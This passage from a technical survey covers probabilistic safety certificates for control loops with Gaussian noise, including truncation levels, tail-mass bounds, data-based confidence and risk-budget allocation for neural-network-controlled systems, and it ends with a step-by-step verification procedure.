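A trajectory visits many states, and the intervals may be wrong at some of them. If each interval is correct with probability p = 0.99, the probability that the intervals at 25 states are all correct is 0.99 when the errors always occur together and 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, when they are independent. Šidák's inequality guarantees at least 0.99²⁵ whatever the correlation, as long as the intervals are centred on the current estimates. But a continuous trajectory passes through infinitely many states, and this lower bound approaches zero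 as the number of states grows. A useful joint probability therefore depends on how smooth d is, which the engineer has to assume when choosing the Gaussian process.

Staying at one state adds no risk, because d is fixed. Over 1,000 steps of hovering, the probability of a value outside the interval remains 0.01. Independent noise with a 0.01 probability of leaving its region at each step would almost certainly leave it at least once in that time.

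Fisac and colleagues reduce the number of states at which the disturbance bound must be correct. In their safety analysis, each state has a value V(x), which is zero at the edge of the computed safe set and positive inside it. They prove that if the bound is correct everywhere on one level set, where V equals some constant, the safe controller can stop the vehicle from crossing that level set, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The proof relies on continuous motion, but in a discrete-time loop the state can jump across a level set without landing on it.

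The probability that the bound is correct on a whole level set is still hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues approximate it with a finite sample of states, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 at once. For real-time use, they propose checking only the current state, which gives only a local guarantee. In one experiment, a quadrotor learning to fly close to the ground flew into a fan's airflow for the first time. The local check made it retreat from the disturbed region, whereas without the check it could hit the ground.

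### Regions that include the estimation error

For Gaussian noise, the Student t distribution accounts exactly for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. If an engineer records N independent disturbances with known mean zero and calculates s, the square root of their mean square, the next disturbance divided by s follows a t distribution with N degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavier than the Gaussian's only because σ is unknown. The next disturbance exceeds 5s in size with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ with 100 records and 7 × 10⁻⁵ with 20. To reduce this probability to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, the value for 5σ when σ is known, the region has to extend to 5.3s with 100 records and 7.2s with 20.

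Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Stochastic Optimal Control For Gaussian Disturbances with Unknown Mean and Variance*, plan the actions of a linear system in advance, using only N recorded noise sequences. Let x be the quantity to limit, such as the position in one direction, and let x̂ and s be its sample mean and sample standard deviation. Their bound is

P(x − x̂ ≥ λs) ≤ 4(√(N+1) + λ)² / (9[λ²N + (√(N+1) + λ)²])

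for any λ above a small threshold. The proof treats the future value as sample N + 1. Its distance from the mean of all N + 1 samples, divided by their standard deviation, has mean 0, variance 1 and a single peak. A one-sided version of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then limits the tail.

This bound is loose mainly because of the inequality, and estimating the parameters adds much less. At λ = 5, the bound is 0.037 with 100 samples and 0.017 with unlimited data, while a Gaussian with known parameters has a one-sided tail of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The inequality holds for any single-peaked distribution, so the bound does not reflect how fast Gaussian tails fall. In the running example with the limit of 1, the failure bound is 0.58 even with unlimited data.

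For a given N, the bound also never falls below 4/(9(N+1)), however large λ is. The running example has 100 one-sided constraints, two at each of 50 steps. A total risk budget of 0.001 for these constraints would require more than 44,000 samples, each recording the noise over the whole horizon.

The method works better with a short horizon and a larger risk budget. Priore and Oishi tested it on a simulated satellite docking with five steps and a risk budget of 0.05, so the constraints had to hold with at least 95% probability. With 1,337 samples, the plan satisfied the constraints in all 100,000 test runs. Its objective value (lower is better) was 23% higher than that of a standard sample-based method, which satisfied the constraints in 99.8% of runs. Another sample-based method satisfied them in only 94.3%. In a separate comparison with 5,000 samples, the objective value was only 2.6% higher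 than when the mean and covariance were known.

### Confidence over data and probability over noise

The probabilities in both calculations above account for randomness in the collected data as well as in the future noise. For the region [−5s, 5s] with 100 records, the probability of an excursion within 50 steps, averaged over all the data sets the engineer might have collected, is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

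Once the engineer has collected the data, s is fixed, and the tail mass may be well above the average. In 5% of data sets, s is at least 12% too low, and the tail mass at one step is at least 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. In 0.1% of data sets, s is at least 21% too low, and the tail mass is at least 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Therefore, with 99.9% confidence over the data, the probability over the noise of an excursion within 50 steps is at most 0.0042.

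In general, let β be the probability that the data produce a bad estimate, and let ε bound the failure probability whenever the estimate is good. Then

P(failure within the horizon) ≤ β + ε,

where the probability on the left covers both data and noise. In the example, β + ε is 0.0052. The term β does not grow with the horizon, because the engineer collects the data once.

Reporting only the sum hides how much of the risk comes from the noise and how much from the data, which matters in practice. Suppose 1,000 boats rely on one data set and the total is 0.001. If it all comes from the noise, about one boat will fail. If it all comes from the data, there is a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong for every boat at once. Building more boats or repeating the mission does not average out the risk from the data.

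Markov's inequality can convert a combined probability into a statement with two probabilities, but the resulting bound is looser than a direct calculation. If the combined probability is q, the failure probability over the noise is at most q/β for all but a fraction β of data sets. With q = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.001, this bound is 0.12, compared with 0.0042 from the direct calculation.

Priore and Oishi conclude that their plan meets the risk limit almost surely, which would mean for practically every data set. However, their proof bounds only the combined probability, and it assumes a fixed λ, although their optimiser chooses λ after seeing the data. Wu and colleagues question a similar step in other work on certificates from data, because a bound for a fixed choice need not hold for one that depends on the samples. The inequality is so loose for Gaussian noise that this gap may rarely matter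 in practice.

### Guarantees without a known distribution

An engineer can also bound the tail mass without assuming any distribution, by fixing the region [−0.5, 0.5] in advance and recording N independent disturbances. If none falls outside the region, the tail mass is at most ln(1000)/N, or about 6.9/N, with 99.9% confidence, because a larger tail mass would have put at least one disturbance outside with probability above 0.999. Showing at this confidence that the tail mass is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a failure bound of 0.001 over 50 steps, takes about 345,000 records, all inside the region.

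Collecting the measurements at ten per second would take just under ten hours. But gusts often last longer than a tenth of a second, so successive measurements are not independent and collection would take longer. Future noise must also follow the same distribution as the recorded noise, which rules out changes such as a thruster failure.

Wu and colleagues state the two probabilities separately: their bound of (1 − ε)^T on the probability of staying in the safe region for T steps holds with confidence 1 − δ over the data. If the function that defines the region has m adjustable parameters, the number of recorded disturbances must be at least

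(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

Raising the confidence level takes little extra data because the required sample size grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. With m = 15, going from 99.9% to 99.9999% confidence takes 32% more data, whereas dividing ε by ten takes ten times as much.

In a two-dimensional example with ε = 0.01, the method guarantees five steps of safety with probability 0.951 at 99.9% confidence. The region covers 65% of the safe set, compared with 45% for a method that allows for every possible disturbance. A polynomial with 15 coefficients needs about 4,400 samples at this ε. Each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation, which took seven and a half minutes. Limiting the total failure probability to 0.001 over 50 steps would need 2.2 million samples.

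Wu and colleagues also give a method based on the average effect of the disturbances, which adds an allowance for sampling error to the bound. In a jet-engine example, an allowance of 0.01 raised the allowed expected increase per step to 0.048, from 0.038 for a known distribution. This method guarantees safety for only one step.

Both methods assume that the disturbance lies in a bounded set, which excludes a full Gaussian. This matters little if the bound is wide enough. One example uses a normal distribution truncated at 6.7 standard deviations, with a tail mass of 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. To extend the guarantee to the full Gaussian, the analyst would add this amount to the failure probability once for each future step and to δ once for each recorded sample.

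*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends data-based certificates to an unlimited horizon, again assuming known dynamics. With additive Gaussian noise, the system eventually leaves any bounded safe set, so no amount of data can make such a guarantee useful there.

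## Choosing the truncation level

Adding the tail mass to the failure bound keeps the bound sound at every truncation level k, so a poor choice of k only makes it looser. Raising k shrinks the tail mass but enlarges the computed sets. At k = 0, the computation ignores the noise and the bound equals the number of steps, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. At very high k, the tail mass is negligible, but the sets are so large that they overlap the unsafe region.

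The truncation level affects soundness only if the analyst drops the tail mass or uses the wrong noise model. If the tail mass is dropped, lowering the level always makes the result look better. At k = 1, the computed state in the running example never leaves [−0.2, 0.2], although 32% of disturbances exceed the truncation level. Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, observe that controllers built on high-confidence uncertainty sets are usually much safer in simulation than their certificates guarantee. The tail mass still has to be counted, because nobody has proved how much safer a given loop is than its certificate guarantees. If the real noise has heavier tails than the model, raising the level helps far less than the Gaussian formula suggests.

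If the noise distribution is known, the analyst can try many levels and report the best result without any statistical correction, because each successful run is itself a proof. If the tail masses come from N recorded disturbances, trying several levels requires a small correction. Keeping 99.9% confidence in 20 candidate regions at once raises the earlier limit on the tail mass from 6.9/N to 9.9/N.

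### The largest level that still verifies

With a yes-or-no reachability tool, the failure bound is the sum of the tail masses. This sum falls as the truncation level k rises, so the best level is the largest one at which the sets still avoid the unsafe region.

The table shows this for the running example over 50 steps. The exact sets rely on the controller being linear, and the loose sets enclose each ReLU between two lines of slope one half. A bound in the last column holds only if the state stays within the limit.

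| Level k | Largest state, exact sets | Largest state, loose sets | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the limit of 1, the best level is 5 for the exact sets and 2.5 for the loose ones. With the limit of 0.6, the exact sets allow level 3, while the loose sets allow only level 1.5, where the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

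In a linear loop that starts from a single state, the sets grow in proportion to k, so one run is enough to find the best level. A loop with a neural network has no such rule, so the analyst has to search. Bisection between 0 and 10 finds the level to within 0.1 in seven runs. At 33 seconds per run, the time CORA took on the noise-free quadrotor, the search takes about four minutes. More precision is rarely worth the time, because near level 5, stopping 0.1 too low raises the bound by a factor of 1.7.

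Bisection assumes that if the tool fails at one level, it also fails at every higher level. This is true of exact reachable sets, because a larger truncation region contains all the disturbances in a smaller one. It can be false for computed sets, because many tools use heuristics to decide where to split a set or how to enclose a neuron. The search may then miss the best level, but the level it finds is still sound.

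Some truncation levels are too high for any verification tool to succeed. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) looks for a disturbance size at which no controller can keep the state inside a target set indefinitely. This threshold applies to an unlimited horizon, so a finite-horizon computation may succeed slightly above it, but it helps show where to end the search.

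### When the tool measures probability inside the cut

If a tool computes the probability mass of violations inside the truncation region exactly, raising the truncation level never loosens the bound. If the tool over-approximates this mass, a wider region may make it count more safe inputs as unsafe, so an intermediate level may give the tightest bound.

Suppose a network has one standard normal input z, and its output is unsafe exactly when z exceeds 3. The true failure probability is 0.00135. A tool divides [−k, k] into 40 equal pieces of width 0.05k and bounds the network's output on each. Assume its bounds are too loose to prove that any input within one piece width of the threshold is safe. The tool then counts every z above 3 − 0.05k as unsafe.

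| Level k | Inner mass counted as unsafe | Tail mass | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00084 | 0.00270 | 0.00354 |
| 3.5 | 0.00213 | 0.00047 | 0.00260 |
| 3.75 | 0.00237 | 0.00018 | 0.00255 |
| 4 | 0.00252 | 0.00006 | 0.00259 |
| 5 | 0.00298 | less than 0.00001 | 0.00298 |
| 6 | 0.00347 | less than 0.00001 | 0.00347 |

The best truncation level k is about 3.73. Above that, raising k adds more wrongly counted probability inside the truncation region than it removes from the tail. A yes-or-no tool with the same looseness could use a level of at most 2.86, where the bound is 0.0043.

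More computation lowers the bound and moves the best truncation level outwards. With 80 pieces, the best level is 3.97 and the bound is 0.0019. The bound changes little near the best level, so an analyst can start where the tail mass is about a tenth of the inner mass and try one level on each side. In StarV's result for the collision-avoidance network, by contrast, almost all of the upper limit was tail mass.

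### How the level grows with the horizon

Suppose the analyst has a risk budget δ for the whole horizon and divides it equally among T steps. Each step may then have a tail mass of δ/T. The tail mass of a normal variable at level k is at most exp(−k²/2), so

k = √(2 ln(T/δ))

is always high enough. The exact level is somewhat lower. The table gives both for δ = 0.001, together with the largest state in the running example at the exact level.

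| Horizon T | Tail mass per step | Exact level | Level from the formula | Largest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.89 | 4.29 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.42 | 4.80 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.89 | 5.26 | 0.98 |

A horizon 100 times as long needs a region only 26% wider. With the limit of 1 in the running example, the analyst can prove a failure probability below 0.001 for any horizon up to about 1,700 steps. Dividing the budget by 1,000 at T = 100 raises the level by only 30%, from 4.42 to 5.73, but the sets then reach 1.15, which exceeds the limit, so the proof fails.

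This small growth in the computed set depends on the loop damping old disturbances. In the random walk, the set grows in proportion to T as well as k. *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods* (2017) reports a related effect for a double integrator, a system whose input changes its velocity and whose velocity changes its position. The method finds starting states from which some controller keeps the system safe with probability at least β. It truncates the Gaussian noise at each of N steps to a disc containing probability β^(1/N). For β = 0.8, the disc's radius grows from 1.79 standard deviations for one step to 2.76 for ten.

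The resulting set of starting states matched a dynamic-programming solution less closely as the horizon grew. Truncation took 0.98 seconds, while dynamic programming took 8.2 seconds on a 41-by-41 grid and 60 seconds on an 82-by-82 grid. With a noise variance of 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.005, truncation came close to the dynamic-programming result.

### Why a higher level can cost more in a network loop

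A network may behave well near its usual states but differently further out. Suppose the actuator in the running example can deliver a control of at most 0.35 in either direction. Two extra ReLU neurons can represent this limit, so the control stops growing once |x| exceeds 0.7. The loop is unchanged inside [−0.7, 0.7], but outside that interval each step moves the state only 0.35 towards zero.

For k up to 3.5, the reachable set stays inside [−0.7, 0.7], and the actuator limit makes no difference. Above 3.5, the largest disturbance is stronger than the largest control, so once the edge of the set has passed 0.7, it moves outwards by 0.1k − 0.35 at every step. By step 50, the set reaches 3.05 at k = 4 and 7.95 at k = 5, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 without the actuator limit.

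The highest truncation level at which the analysis proves the limit of 1 is now just under 3.57, which raises the failure bound from 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.018. The actual failure probability is below 10⁻⁷, because the two loops behave identically until the state passes 0.7, which it almost never does.

These are the exact reachable sets. A tool that encloses ReLUs between straight lines computes larger ones. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the tightest straight upper line lies |l|u/(u − l) above the ReLU at its switching point. For the neuron that switches at x = 0.7, this error is zero if the state does not exceed 0.7, 0.09 if the state ranges over [−0.8, 0.8], and 0.26 if it ranges over [−1, 1]. A larger network has many switching points, and each increase in k may bring more of them into the set.

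Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a bound that separates these effects. For a continuous-time loop and a tool that computes boxes, the distance at time t between the edges of the box and a true trajectory is at most

e^(ct)·(initial width) + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)·(ℓᵤE + ℓ_wD).

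Here E is the largest error in the bounds on the network's output, D measures the width of the disturbance range, and ℓᵤ and ℓ_w measure how strongly the control and the disturbance affect the state. The rate c is negative if the computed boxes contract and positive if they expand.

The truncation level k affects several terms in this formula. D is proportional to k. E tends to grow with k, because the tool must bound the network over a wider box. The rate c is the worst value over all the boxes, so including more states can raise it but not lower it. If c changes from negative to positive, the error grows exponentially instead of levelling off.

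Splitting the boxes can recover some of the loss. Harapanahalli and colleagues tested this on a four-variable vehicle model and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With a fixed partition of the starting states, bounding the network separately on smaller pieces reduced the volume of the final set from 1.99 to 0.80 and increased the computation time from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. Their adaptive method, which splits a box only where it is about to grow too wide, reached a volume of 0.79 in 3.3 seconds.

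Errors can compound in the same way without a neural network. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) tested a method that covers every noise sequence within a known bound and every model consistent with the recorded data. The uncertainty about the model multiplies the current set, so a larger set gains more uncertainty at the next step. Between the first and fifth steps, the volume of the method's sets grew by a factor of 3.1 million, compared with 2.2 for sets that had to cover only a chosen fraction of trajectories.

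Julian and Kochenderfer varied the disturbance bound directly for the car in the valley. The proof held for bounds up to 0.25, and worst-case simulations succeeded for any bound below 0.5. If the disturbance were normal with standard deviation 0.1, the proof would allow truncation at 2.5 standard deviations, while the simulations suggest that the loop can tolerate nearly 5. The tail mass per step is 0.012 at 2.5 standard deviations and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ at 5, so halving the truncation level multiplies the tail mass by about 22,000. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap between proof and simulation to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

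### Dividing the risk budget

The simplest way to divide a risk budget δ is into equal shares. With n independent noise components and T steps, each component gets a tail mass of δ/(nT) at each step. Modares and colleagues do almost the same for an n × N matrix of Gaussian disturbances, requiring each entry to stay in its interval with probability (1 − δ)^(1/(nN)).

Researchers in control and planning have long used unequal shares. They usually divide the risk among constraints on the state, such as avoiding a particular obstacle at a particular step, but the same inequality applies to tail masses. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the idea to Ono and Williams (2008) and treats risk as a limited resource to allocate where it helps most. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) cites Blackmore and Ono (2009)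 for optimising the shares and mentions fixing them in advance as a simpler alternative. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same condition, that the shares add up to no more than the total.

Equal shares waste risk on constraints that are never close to being violated. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the true risk at each step after optimisation was far below the assigned risk when the shares were equal. The two nearly matched over the whole horizon after an iterative procedure had reallocated the risk. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) shows that a planner can assign zero risk to constraints that its chosen path makes irrelevant. This improves on equal shares without further optimisation. Optimising the path and the shares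 together makes the problem non-convex.

For truncation, the gain can be large if only the final state matters. In the running example, a disturbance that occurred j steps before the most recent one contributes only 0.5ʲ times its size to the final state. The analyst can therefore truncate early disturbances very far out at almost no cost and leave most of the budget for the last few. For a loop that multiplies the state by L at each step, the smallest final set for a given total tail mass has levels

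kⱼ² = k₀² + 2j·ln(1/L),

where k₀ is the level for the most recent disturbance. With these levels, moving a little risk from one disturbance to another no longer shrinks the set.

With T = 50 and a budget of 0.001, equal shares put every cut at 4.27 standard deviations and keep the final state within 0.853. Optimal shares put the cut at 3.47 for the last disturbance, 3.66 for the one before it and 8.94 for the first, and keep the final state within 0.731. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the final state is 0.978 with equal shares but still 0.731 with optimal shares, because the additional early disturbances have almost no effect on the final state. If the limit of 1 applied only at step 50, optimal shares would lower the failure bound from 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

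When the limit applies at every step, most of this gain disappears, since each disturbance is the most recent one at some step. The state starts at zero, so the analyst can truncate the first few disturbances slightly further out, but this lowers the bound for the limit of 1 by only about 7%. Unequal shares are more useful when the vehicle is near an obstacle for only part of its route. Even optimal shares do not account for disturbances cancelling each other, so 0.731 is still nearly twice the exact 99.9% limit of 0.380 for the final state.

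The same rule applies to noise components that differ in their effect. If one component moves the state towards the unsafe set a tenth as far per standard deviation as another, the analyst should truncate the weaker component at about 4.91 standard deviations when the stronger one is truncated at 4.42. The weaker component then uses about a tenth as much of the budget.

The analyst can also choose the region's shape. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) points out that many regions have the required probability mass and proposes using several of them. Each region gives a set of starting states for which safety is proved, and the guarantee holds for every state in the union of these sets.

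### When the shares come from data

Dividing the budget is much more demanding if the analyst has to estimate the tails from data. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift*, study a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, a neural network controller and Gaussian noise. They want a set that contains the whole 100-step trajectory with probability 99.99%. Dividing the allowed 0.0001 equally among 12 components and 100 steps leaves 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ for each component at each step.

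For known Gaussian noise, such a division would raise the truncation level from 3.89 to 5.36. If the distribution is unknown, the analyst needs enough samples to estimate a quantile that far into the tail. An earlier method that used this division would have needed at least 24 million calibration samples.

Hashemi and colleagues avoid the split by giving each trajectory a single score. They train a second neural network to predict a trajectory from its starting state, then compare its predictions with simulations. The score is the largest of the 1,200 prediction errors, each scaled so that positions, angles and speeds are comparable. If a new trajectory's score is below the estimated 99.99% quantile, all 1,200 errors are within their limits. Estimating that quantile requires only about 10,000 trajectories, and the experiment used 20,000. All 10,000 test trajectories stayed inside the computed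 set.

As in Priore and Oishi's bound, the probability is taken over both the recorded data and the new trajectory. For known, independent Gaussian noise, a single maximum score would bring almost no benefit, because the union bound is already nearly exact when the tail masses are small. A single maximum score helps when data is limited, because it needs less of it, and when large errors tend to occur together.

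### Using several levels at once

A controller that plans with reachable sets can use several probability levels at once. Cao and Coogan (2025), in *Safe and Performant Control via Efficient Overapproximation*, compute sets for four levels, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and combine them in one optimisation objective. Overlap between a set and the obstacle adds a penalty proportional to the set's level, and overlap with the goal adds a reward scaled the same way. The sets are nested, so states in the innermost set are counted four times, once for each level.

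This was tested on a simulated car with unknown friction between 0.1 and 0.6. The optimiser planned a single 1.5-second manoeuvre, which was simulated 1,000 times.

| Levels used | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 580 | 0 |
| 0.25 only | 719 | 256 |
| All four | 651 | 0 |

In a second test, the controller replanned at every step. It reached the goal in an average of 12.3 steps over ten runs with all four levels, 16.2 with level 1 alone and 13.9 with level 0.25 alone. Each step took 75 seconds to compute with all four levels and 12 seconds with level 1 alone.

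Cao and Coogan use the levels to choose actions, and their weighted penalty does not bound the failure probability. With all four levels, the outermost set may overlap the obstacle, so the absence of collisions in 1,000 runs is only experimental evidence of safety. The friction in their experiments is also bounded, and the controller is not a neural network. For a neural network control loop with Gaussian noise, an engineer could use several levels during design, then certify the controller at one level and add the tail probability to the failure bound.

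### A procedure

1. Count every random variable that the analysis has to truncate, divide the risk budget by that number and look up the level. A drone with three independent noise sources, a known starting state, 200 steps and a budget of 0.001 has 600 variables, which gives k = 4.79.

2. Run the reachability tool at that level. If the sets avoid the unsafe region, the budget is proved, and a search at higher levels may give a smaller bound.

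3. If the run fails, repeat it without noise. If the tool still finds an overlap with the unsafe region, no truncation level will help. Either the controller is unsafe or the enclosure of the noise-free loop is too loose, and simulations from the states in question may show which.

4. If the noise-free run succeeds, use bisection to find the highest level that verifies. Check where the sets start to grow quickly as k rises, and which neurons begin to switch there. Spend extra computation on splitting the sets at those points.

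5. Move the budget towards the steps and components that bring the sets closest to the unsafe region, and truncate the others further out. Keep the total fixed and run the tool again.

6. If the level is still too low although simulated trajectories stay far from the limit, the worst-case treatment of the noise is probably the main cause. Use a tool that measures probability inside the cut, bound the total deviation or, if there are few state variables, use a grid.

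7. Recalculate the tail masses with a larger standard deviation while keeping the regions fixed in physical units. This takes no new reachability computation. In the running example, a standard deviation 10% above the assumed value turns level 5 into level 4.55 and raises the bound from 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.
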